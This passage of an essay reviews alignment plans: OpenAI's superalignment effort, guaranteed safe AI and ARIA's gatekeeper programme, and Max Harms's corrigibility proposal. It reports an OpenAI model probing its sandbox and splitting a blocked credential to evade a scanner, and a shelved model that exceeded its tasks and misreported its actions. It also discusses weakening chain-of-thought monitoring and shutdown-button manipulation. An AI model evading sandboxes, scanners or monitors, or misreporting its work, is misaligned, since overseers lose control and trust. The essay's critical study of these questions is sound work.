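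EleutherAI, a research group that studies openly available models, found the basic effect on all 21 sets of language questions where there was room for improvement. Most of its attempts to strengthen the effect failed. Boosting the student's confidence helped on 16 of the 21 sets, but the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. EleutherAI noted that even if a model generalises as its developers hope, somebody has to verify this with a check more reliable than ordinary human supervision. Developers lack such a check for superhuman models. Leike had made much the same point in 2022, writing that developers who rely on generalisation without evaluating the results are "flying blind".

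None of these experiments involved a student model with a reason to resist its training. OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its announcement that future models might detect supervision and undermine it. A model that can learn to answer correctly despite its supervisor's honest mistakes could still do this.

### Must the helper already be aligned?

If people have to trust an AI before they let it do alignment research, they seem to need to solve alignment first. OpenAI raised this problem itself in 2022, listing as one of the plan's limitations that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned". The blog post *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce* welcomed the money and attention in 2023, but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan and couldn't see how it made the hard parts any easier.

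Researchers at MIRI objected more specifically that good alignment research takes creative planning towards goals, the same ability that makes an AI dangerous. Leike replied that much weaker systems could clearly help, and gave the example of a program that proves theorems. A simple proof checker can verify each proof, so nobody has to trust the program that wrote it.

His broader reply was that checking research is easier than doing it. His evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, where writing a paper takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Even so, review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would already agree 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), so reviewers evidently notice something about quality but miss a good deal.

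Leike also argued that if alignment research were as hard to check as to do, human researchers would be stuck too, because anyone who found a solution couldn't convince the others. This is a good reason not to single out research done by AI as uncheckable. But human researchers seldom try to sabotage the field, and Leike accepted that deliberately deceptive work may be much harder to check. For example, someone who controls the random numbers in a training run can plant a hidden flaw in the model, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick will approve the code.

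He also had an answer to obfuscated arguments, the problem that Barnes and Christiano had found in debate. He proposed that researchers reject any work an AI can't justify, even if that means losing some good work. That is sensible as long as reviewers can tell a real justification from a false one. The history of debate suggests that learning to do so can be slow, since researchers took two years after the original paper to find this weakness.

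*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* argues that AI research assistants could make AI dangerously capable before anyone has solved alignment. It quotes Leike, who wrote in March 2022 that a system very similar to his planned assistant might speed up AI in general more than it sped up alignment. By December he was arguing that companies would automate AI research anyway, and that once they had, they could easily move computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer. He thought extra resources were "much easier to request" than a halt to work that colleagues were excited about.

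### The end of the team

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the work of Leike's team. They told him that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more computing power. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

The promise was also vague. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the last year. Under the reading most generous to OpenAI, the company could have supplied very little by 2024 and still kept the promise later.

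OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members, ten months into the four years, after Sutskever left in May 2024 and Leike resigned two days after the news. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said its research teams would absorb the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Its president, Greg Brockman, and chief executive, Sam Altman, said they were willing to delay releases over safety concerns.

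The team broke up before it had built an automated alignment researcher, so none of this is evidence that one can't work. But it does count against one of Leike's arguments, which assumed that safety researchers would be able to get computing power when they needed it. They couldn't at OpenAI, even though the company had publicly promised it to them and a co-founder was leading the team. Leike was writing about a later stage, when machines would do most of the research, but by then everyone else would have more uses for the same computers.

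### Is alignment nearly solved?

By early 2026 some researchers doubted that alignment needed a breakthrough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative work, Transformer reported, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, had sharply cut his estimate of the risk of extinction. Garriga-Alonso mainly argues that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He doesn't expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, because models cost so much to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far progressed very smoothly.

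Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, disagrees. He thinks the crucial problem is overseeing systems that are smarter than people, and nobody has yet seen how today's methods cope with that. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that simple forms of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but he still thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, thinks the problem is solvable but insists that it hasn't been solved yet.

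They seem to disagree less about current models than about whether failures will stay small enough to learn from. OpenAI published a useful case that July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had built a model to work alone for very long periods, and the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During one internal test, researchers told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them to GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results to GitHub.

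In another test, it tried to get other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked its login credential, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote openly that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed such behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour and missed only minor cases.

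This is a fairly good example of what Garriga-Alonso means, since the model failed, the damage was small and the developers learned from it. It is less reassuring about Leike's plan. He had chosen theorem proving as a safe kind of help because anyone can check a proof. This model could do important mathematics, but checking its mathematics would not have exposed its habit of getting round restrictions. Leike had described a narrow program, but OpenAI had chosen to build a general-purpose model instead.

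### Seven months before the deadline

AI can now make real contributions to research, something that may have looked like science fiction in 2023. When OpenAI's long-running model got round its sandbox, it was working on a benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had found a better way to shrink the adjustments to the network as training goes on, and several later record-setting entries credited its method, including one by another AI, Claude Opus 4.7. But this was research on training AI in general, so the same skill could speed up the development of more dangerous systems, as Leike's critics had feared.

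OpenAI's current chief scientist still wants to build the automated researcher, and in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) puts building one and working with it on alignment first among the company's priorities. But he is much less optimistic than Leike and Sutskever were. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

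Part of his concern is that OpenAI is losing its best way to see what its models are doing. It mainly relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this text, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He also thinks it unlikely that researchers will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models generalise, at least without help from more powerful AI. The original objection applies here too, because people would need such a theory to know whether to trust that help.

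Pachocki did report that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Three weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due in October, and its intended uses included ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within its authorised tasks and reported what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

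OpenAI deserves some credit for measuring a problem and giving up a planned product, as Brockman and Altman had said in 2024 they would be willing to do. But the decision also shows that a newer model can be worse aligned than the one before it, whereas the 2022 plan relied on each generation helping to improve the next. Exceeding instructions and misreporting actions are also two of the worst faults a research assistant could have.

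OpenAI abandoned Superalignment in 2024. The idea of an automated alignment researcher is untested, because nobody has yet handed the problem over to one and shown that its answers can be trusted. Weak-to-strong generalisation is real, but the effect has so far been weak on the task closest to alignment. The deadline is still seven months away, which is a long time at the present speed of AI research. However, the 2023 footnote required a solution that convinces the field, and OpenAI's own chief scientist is not yet convinced. The promise of computing power failed first, and Leike and Sutskever had attached no warning to it, though they were reasonably careful about the science and said they might fail there.

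## Guaranteed safe AI (2022 to 2026): mathematical proof of safety

Leike gave a theorem-proving program as an example of AI help that nobody would have to trust. Guaranteed safe AI extends this idea to an AI's actions. Before the AI may act, someone must prove that its actions will stay within agreed limits, and a checker must accept the proof.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, defined the approach and brought together several earlier proposals, including 15 principles for verifying AI that Sanjit Seshia and others published in 2022. Russell, who had already called for "provably beneficial" AI, was one of the 17 authors. The approach has three parts:

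- A world model describes how the AI's surroundings respond to its actions, and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model says, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. Unlike several earlier blueprints, this one doesn't require designers to install a goal in the AI.

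Dalrymple and colleagues also require that a specification, unlike an open-ended utility function, be possible to satisfy completely, so that the AI gains nothing by going to extremes. Wiener's bottle factory always scores higher by making another bottle, but a factory that only has to keep its emissions below a limit can stop reducing them once it meets the limit.

### A gatekeeper for the electricity grid

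David Dalrymple also directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) proposed building a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid.

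*How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) explains why power grids need mathematical proof of safety. Operators don't know exactly how close they are to a blackout, so they keep spare gas and coal plants running even when renewable energy is plentiful. An AI could reduce this waste, but tests would cover only a tiny fraction of the situations it might meet. In Dalrymple's scheme, engineers use AI to help them turn rules, such as a minimum voltage, into equations. The AI that will run the grid must prove that its actions will obey these rules in every situation the grid model allows, and a separate proof-checker must accept the proof before anyone uses the AI.

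Here is a much simplified example with invented numbers. A town needs between 80 and 100 megawatts over the next hour. Its solar farm supplies between 20 and 40, and its gas plant can supply up to 50. A battery holds 60 megawatt-hours and can release up to 50 megawatts. These figures are the world model. The specification requires that supply always meets demand and that at least 20 megawatt-hours remain in the battery at the end of the hour.

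To save fuel, an AI proposes running the gas plant at 30 megawatts. In a typical hour the town needs 90 and the solar farm supplies 30, so the battery supplies the other 30 and ends the hour half full. But in the worst hour the model allows, the town needs 100 and the solar farm supplies only 20, so the battery must supply 50 and ends the hour with 10 megawatt-hours. This breaks the specification, so the gatekeeper refuses the plan. If the AI raises the gas plant to 40 megawatts, the battery ends the worst hour with exactly 20 megawatt-hours and the plan passes.

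Nobody could work through every case like this for a real grid with a neural network in control. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann suggests looking for certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling until a system settles, like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. Researchers who show that a controller always makes such a quantity fall have shown that the system will settle, without tracing every path it could take. They can train one neural network to find a certificate for another, and a small, trusted program can check the result.

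### From "the only path" to a ladder of levels

Eight months before the 2024 paper, two of its authors, Tegmark and Omohundro, made a much bolder case in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI* (2023). They argued that provably safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "soon be technically feasible" and that even the most intelligent machine can't do what is provably impossible.

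Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to require proofs of safety for machinery as well as AI. They considered a scenario described by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, in which terrorists use an AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Their proposal would stop the terrorists at every stage, because the design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would not work without a proof of safety. This would require a global standard that every maker of powerful chips followed.

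The abstract makes a narrower claim than the title, that the paper's approach is the only path "which guarantees" safe, controlled AGI. This is close to true by definition, since only a proof can give a mathematical guarantee. The title implies that AGI cannot be controlled any other way, which the paper does not come close to proving.

Tegmark and Omohundro also admitted that language models look "far too messy" to verify easily. They expected neural networks to discover useful methods, which other software would rewrite as ordinary code whose properties people could prove. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described doing this with a black-box AI that had learned to add. An automated tool turned what the AI had learned into a Python program, and his group proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the AI never saw in training. He called this a toy example,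 but thought it made a ban on AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds easier to defend. The leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks, and nobody seems to have rewritten one this way.

The 2024 paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro co-authored, covers a range of approaches rather than a single path. It sorts world models into six levels, specifications into eight and verifiers into eleven. The table shows a few of these levels.

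| | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | None needed, because the proof holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Handwritten rules for a few limited properties | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated search for inputs that make the AI fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

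Only the top three levels of verifier give strong guarantees. But Dalrymple and colleagues wanted researchers to work on weaker and stronger methods at the same time, since nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive. They thought partial successes, such as secure remote off switches, would be useful even if the most ambitious plans failed. They also wrote that their approach "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees.

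This is much better calibrated than the 2023 title. It is still ambitious, because they offered the approach as a general solution to AI safety. They admitted that someone would have to define "harmful" for an AI that gives advice, and a rough substitute may fail once a capable AI starts optimising for it, as smiles did in Hibbard's design. The highest level of specification, which covers everything people might want, restates the alignment problem without solving it.

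### A proof covers the model

Suppose thick cloud cuts the town's solar power to 5 megawatts when demand is at its highest. The gas plant is supplying 40, so the battery would have to release 55, but its limit is 50, and part of the town loses power. The proof is still correct, because it covers only hours in which the solar farm supplies at least 20 megawatts.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that this problem rules out strong guarantees against the AI threats that worry people most, at least in the near term. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed,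 and an analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

Biology is harder to model than a spacecraft. Dickson argued that the only precise way to predict what a new virus will do to a person is to simulate both for years. In 2022, researchers could simulate 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also have to measure a body in enough detail to start the simulation. A long project at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 million gigabytes of data. Even with a valid proof that a DNA machine is safe, a buyer would have to check that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with no defects or hidden changes.

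One reader complained that nobody had proposed simulating whole bodies, which is partly right. The 2024 paper suggests DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking for specific pathogens is a much narrower problem. But it also suggests an AI that could verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below some limit, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that proposal. His claim that advocates mostly expect failure rates of zero is less fair, since the 2024 definition also allows a proven limit on the probability of failure.

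*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier, related warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant "when physics next gets revised." This objection seems weaker than Dickson's. Dalrymple and colleagues answer, plausibly, that current theories are accurate enough for the conditions in which AI operates. But they concede in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

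Some critics objected more to the claims than to the method. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) said he quite liked formal verification but had seen many papers that "substantially over-claim".

### Margins, monitors and backups

Dalrymple and colleagues wanted modellers to err on the side of caution, since they did not assume that anyone could build a perfect model. For instance, the model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting exactly what the person will do. The verifier then has to show that the AI is safe in every case.

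The town's grid shows that more cautious assumptions leave fewer plans that pass. If the modellers allow for solar power as low as 10 megawatts, the only plan that passes is to run the gas plant at full power. If they allow for no solar power at all, no plan passes, because even with the plant at full power, the battery falls to 10 megawatt-hours in the worst hour. Someone has to use judgment rather than proof to decide which unlikely events to leave out.

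Dalrymple and colleagues also wanted to monitor the AI while it runs. If observations stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller takes over. They point out that just switching off the AI could be dangerous, for example in a moving car. In the town, the monitor would detect solar power falling below 20 megawatts, and the backup would turn the gas plant up to 50. The battery would then have to release only 45 megawatts, which it can do. This would keep the lights on as long as the monitor detects the drop in time and the gas plant responds quickly enough.

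The paper also shows how to discount a guarantee for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a 0.1% chance of error per hour, the guaranteed probability of safety is 97.6% for a day but only 49% for 30 days. This decline is a good reason to approve an AI for a short period and then require it to pass again, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. But the 0.1% has to be estimated from experience or judgement, and the final figure is no more reliable than that estimate.

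The paper has a more ambitious answer to people who think the world is too complicated to model. It argues that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside an AI, and the paper itself doubts that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. A guarantee is also harder to achieve than an attack, because it has to cover every plan rather than just one that works. The paper is more convincing when it argues that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing them down where other people can challenge them.

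These replies work fairly well for a power grid, where engineers know what to measure and have a backup plant to switch on. They work much less well for an AI that talks to millions of people, because it is unclear what a monitor would measure or what safe state a backup could return to.

### The programme changes course

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) defined success as producing a scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees was a workable route to very capable systems. The programme would also make society more resilient, reducing the danger from "rogue AIs" to "an acceptable level within an acceptable time frame".

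ARIA divided the work into mathematical tools, machine learning and applications. It set aside £18 million for one non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning. The applications included the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex*, which aims to let AI coordinate devices at the edges of the electricity grid. Power companies had not adopted such methods because they lacked safety guarantees.

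In June 2025 Dalrymple called the planned facility for producing safeguarded AI "the central output of all of our research". That November, ARIA cancelled the machine learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, so a special team was worth much less. When he told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants, the agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately.

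Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme with Dalrymple, was its director by May 2026. Her thesis gives two reasons for the change. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme, which runs until the end of 2027, would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency will fund teams to write critical software with machine-checked proofs, while another team tries to break it.

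The first reason is partly good news for the blueprint, because AI learned to write proofs without a special programme. The second is more damaging, because a gatekeeper restrains only the AI of people who agree to use one, and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needed almost universal agreement. They were right that people could check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it was aligned, but Ammann concedes that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of her open questions is whether to assume that leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

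In January 2026, Transformer reports, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the probability of AI causing human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. According to the article, he thought current models were more aligned than he had expected, which made him optimistic about using AI to keep other AI in check.

Neither reason involves proof. The 2024 paper had warned that testing could hardly rule out an AI that behaves well only because it recognises the test. Dalrymple can consistently think that good behaviour makes disaster less likely without ruling it out, and even a 5% risk is serious. Still, his new estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI.

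### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The clearest success for formal verification came outside ARIA's programme. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that other programs reuse). Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. For comparison, verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, had taken 20 person-years.

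The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. Such a test can't try every input, because there are more than 2<sup>500,000,000</sup> possible inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. Claude proved that the programs would exit normally on all of them, without a crash or a memory error. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantee covers 239 starting points for tests and applies to a model of one kind of computer, a RISC-V machine running Linux.

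Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs run to 180 million lines, so nobody will read them all. Ten months earlier, Kleppmann (2025) had explained in *Prediction* that this need not matter, because however much nonsense an AI writes, a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. He predicted that AI would make formal verification mainstream. Anthropic's result is good evidence that he was right about the cost of verification, although most software still has no such proofs.

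Claude succeeded on a problem where both the specification and the world model are unusually easy to write. Nearly everyone agrees that a program shouldn't crash. Engineers designed the processor to follow written rules, so a model of it can be almost exact, unlike a model of a human body or an economy.

Even for software, a proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that its output is correct. A program could sort a list into the wrong order and still exit normally. Somebody could in principle prove that the software running a language model never crashes, because it is ordinary code that multiplies and adds numbers. But the proof wouldn't show whether the model's answer will help someone make a poison. To prove that it won't, people would need a precise definition of a harmful answer and a model of what readers might do with it.

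Proofs about software can still make AI safer indirectly. The OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox got its results out. A sandbox proven to have no such hole would have blocked that route, though it wouldn't have stopped the model from persuading someone to let it out. Verified software would also be harder for a malicious AI to hack. These benefits support both sides of the debate. Tegmark and Omohundro had put cybersecurity at the top of their list of early challenges, and Dickson had recommended verifying the code behind power plants and water treatment, while looking elsewhere for answers to the most serious threats.

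As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes are more likely to be in what people chose to prove. Ammann likewise says that people will need to examine specifications and assumptions especially carefully. AI can help by suggesting cases that a draft specification overlooks, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want.

Guaranteed safe AI has narrowed to systems that people can describe precisely, such as software and perhaps electricity grids. It remains untested for general-purpose AI acting in the open world, because nobody has written a world model and specification good enough to try. ARIA has replaced its original plan to win international support for gatekeepers. Tegmark and Omohundro were largely right that AI would soon be good at proving theorems, and in 2023 they could already point to programs that proved most of the theorems in a large database.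 Their confidence also depended on people being able to model the world and specify safety well enough, but they had no comparable evidence for either.

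## Corrigibility as the single goal (2024): a design its author found faults in

In June 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposed giving an AI only one goal, to help people correct it. He did the work independently of MIRI and published it with a formula that he warned was almost certainly inadequate. In November 2025 he reported that an AI following the formula would ruin the world.

### Why an off switch is hard to specify

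An AI that gets a fixed score for shutting down usually has a reason either to stop people from pressing its shutdown button or to make them press it. Soares and colleagues considered several remedies in 2015 and found flaws in all of them.

If programmers subtract points for deception but an AI still gains by misleading them, it will look for a kind of deception the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues thought that building a machine that runs this search was already a mistake. By analogy, they argued that nobody should fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to counteract the heating coil.

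They didn't think uncertainty about the goal was enough either. An AI built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when people tried to switch it off to stop it drugging them.

Their most developed attempt was utility indifference, a technique from co-author Stuart Armstrong. If people press the button, the AI gets a bonus that raises its expected score to what it would have been if they hadn't. The bonus has to keep changing because the AI's prospects change. An AI that wins the lottery, for example, has more to lose by shutting down.

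This removes the AI's motive to give anything up for either outcome, but it also means the AI won't give anything up to keep its off switch working. If it writes the software for a fleet of construction machines, it won't accept the slightest inconvenience to make them stop when people press the button.

The AI may also use the button to escape bad luck. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5 points. But it could build a small arm that presses the button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the AI would expect 10 points without a press, and the bonus would give it the same 10 after a press. It therefore builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach its button might respond to bad luck by doing something destructive so that people would press it.

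Soares and colleagues wanted an AI that understands that it may be flawed, but they admitted that they were far from expressing this idea mathematically.

### Only one goal

In *0. CAST* (Corrigibility as Singular Target), the introduction to a series of essays, Harms (2024) argued that corrigibility is one simple property. He thought obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from it, so he considered it a mistake for MIRI to have studied them separately in 2015. He compared this to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together. If the half-finished animal is dead, that is little evidence about whether a whole one would live.

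An AI whose goal was to cure cancer would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it couldn't achieve that goal once it was shut down. Harms's AI would work on cancer only because its principal, the person or group it answers to, had told it to. If the principal changed the order or shut the AI down, that wouldn't conflict with the AI's goal.

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives examples that could be used to teach a model corrigibility. In one, an AI finds the refrigerator door open and closes it, because the principal can easily warm the food up later but can't make spoiled food fresh again. It then tells the principal what it did. This counts as corrigible. In another, the principal tells the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. This counts as a failure, however kind it seems, because the AI was pursuing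 something other than the principal's control over it.

Developers could train such an AI by ordinary methods. They would start with a pre-trained model, train it on examples like these, and look for new situations in which it behaved badly. They would add those situations to the training and make the model more intelligent only gradually.

Harms expected the first attempt to produce an imperfectly corrigible AI, but he thought such mistakes might be easier to fix with corrigibility than with other goals. Most AIs would protect their goals from change, whereas a mostly corrigible one will tend to let its developers fix its remaining faults, and may help them. He called this an attractor basin, like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it lands. Paul Christiano had used the same image earlier.

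### How sure he was

Harms was confident in the concept of corrigibility. He called it "a single, intuitive property" that people could learn to emulate without too much work, and he thought it was a better target than human values or a mixture of goals.

He was much less confident that anyone would survive the attempt. He thought there were good reasons to expect doom even if developers took every precaution, and that the world should stop making AI more capable until the science caught up. He also gave a reason why almost-corrigible AIs might become less corrigible over time, and said he didn't know which tendency would be stronger. In October 2025 he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his own agenda was "extremely dangerous".

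He also worried about misuse. A corrigible AI whose principal ordered it to build a biological weapon would check repeatedly that the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. The plan therefore needs a wise principal as well as successful training.

Harms's claim that the concept is intuitive has not held up especially well, even among people who like the concept. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (McCluskey, 2024) rewrites his argument for a wider audience and describes a corrigible AI as one that does what a fully informed version of the user would want. Seth Herd, who had given Harms early feedback, also thought a corrigible AI was roughly one that does what its principal wants. Harms replied that this wasn't his proposal, because an AI that was sure it knew better than its principal might then refuse to shut down, as in assistance games. If sympathetic readers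 can confuse the two ideas, the people who write the training examples might too.

### A formula for power

Harms illustrated the difference with a queen called Alice. Her servants ignore her orders but read her body language and always bring her favourite food. Alice gets what she wants, but she has no power because nothing she says makes a difference. Harms wanted a measure on which she would score zero.

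In a simplified version of his formula, *f*(*p*, *a*) is the outcome when a person's real values are *p* and they act like someone with values *a*. Let *v* and *v*′ be two sets of values picked independently from a fixed list, and let *v*(outcome) be how good an outcome is by the standard of *v*. Then

power = average of *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − average of *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))

Both terms score the outcome by *v*, and in both the person's real values are *v*′. In the first term the person acts as if they held *v*, and in the second, which is subtracted, they act on *v*′. If the servants ignore Alice's actions, the two terms are equal and her power is zero, as Harms intended.

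To discourage brainwashing, Harms's complete measure of corrigibility multiplied the AI's effect on the principal's power by a number that falls if the AI changes the principal's values. Harms pointed out in 2024 that the measure would also discourage the AI from talking to the principal about the history of philosophy, and that it included nothing to keep the AI safe if the AI's picture of the world was wrong.

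He had expected that an AI that maximised power would obey. The AI could raise the total by making the term after the minus sign as bad as possible, but he thought it could do little damage there because it would see only *v*′, not the *v* that sets the score. He overlooked that the AI can check whether a person's actions match their real values.

Suppose a principal is equally likely to want a garden or a pool. The one they want is worth 1 point, the other is worth 0, and a ruined world is worth −1 either way. One AI always builds what the principal asks for. Another ruins the world if the principal asks for what they really want, and otherwise obeys.

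When *v* favours the garden and *v*′ the pool, the term before the minus sign describes someone who wants a pool but asks for a garden. Both AIs build the garden, which scores 1 under *v*. In the term after the minus sign, the same person asks for a pool. The obedient AI builds it, which scores 0 under *v*, so the difference is 1. The other AI sees that the request is sincere and ruins the world, which scores −1, so the difference is 2.

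| What the AI does | *v* and *v*′ are the same (half of cases) | *v* and *v*′ differ (half of cases) | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Ruins the world if the request is sincere, otherwise obeys | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 1 − (−1) = 2 | 1.0 |

The formula gives a higher score to the AI that ruins the world. That AI obeys only people who ask for something they don't want, and in practice people mostly ask for what they want. Harms thought an AI following the formula might take over the Earth and torture people, since it would look for outcomes that are terrible under the widest range of values.

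The obvious repair is to delete everything after the minus sign. In this example, the obedient AI then scores 1 and the destructive one 0. But Harms saw another danger, that an AI given unclear orders might start gathering power because power would help with most of the things the principal could have meant. He also tried a more complicated repair, then recommended discarding the formula.

### How the error came to light

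Harms found the flaw while working through a toy problem that a reader had asked him about. The formula had been public for 17 months, and as far as he could tell, no one else had noticed the flaw. *0. CAST* thanks nine people for feedback or collaboration, but Harms later said that few people had examined the math, and that he knew of no colleague at MIRI who had checked it seriously.

He had nearly found the problem himself. In the 2024 essay containing the formula, he noted that an AI could increase power by making outcomes worse in the half of the formula after the minus sign. He wrote that he wasn't sure how worried to be about this and that it probably needed more thought.

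Harms had also warned that it would be a grave mistake to make formulas like his central to training a powerful AI, and said he trusted carefully chosen examples more. Yet a year later, he and Potham listed training on a formal measure of corrigibility among their planned experiments, citing his essay. This was only one of five proposed methods, and they wanted to try it on fairly small models. But Harms was still suggesting that people use the formula, five months before he found out what it rewarded.

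Harms added corrections to the original essays, including the line "My attempted formalism failed catastrophically." The main proposal doesn't depend on the formula, since developers would train on examples, but without a working formula there is no precise statement of what those examples are supposed to teach.

### A bowl that may not be there

Harms made two other corrections at the same time that matter more for the strategy. Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that the image of a basin was misleading. It suggests that an AI whose behaviour is nearly corrigible needs only a small change to become fully corrigible, but a small improvement in behaviour might require a very different network. Harms imagined that neural networks could get close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. Developers would then seem close to their goal but could reach it only by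 building an almost entirely new kind of mind, and a change that large could easily make things worse.

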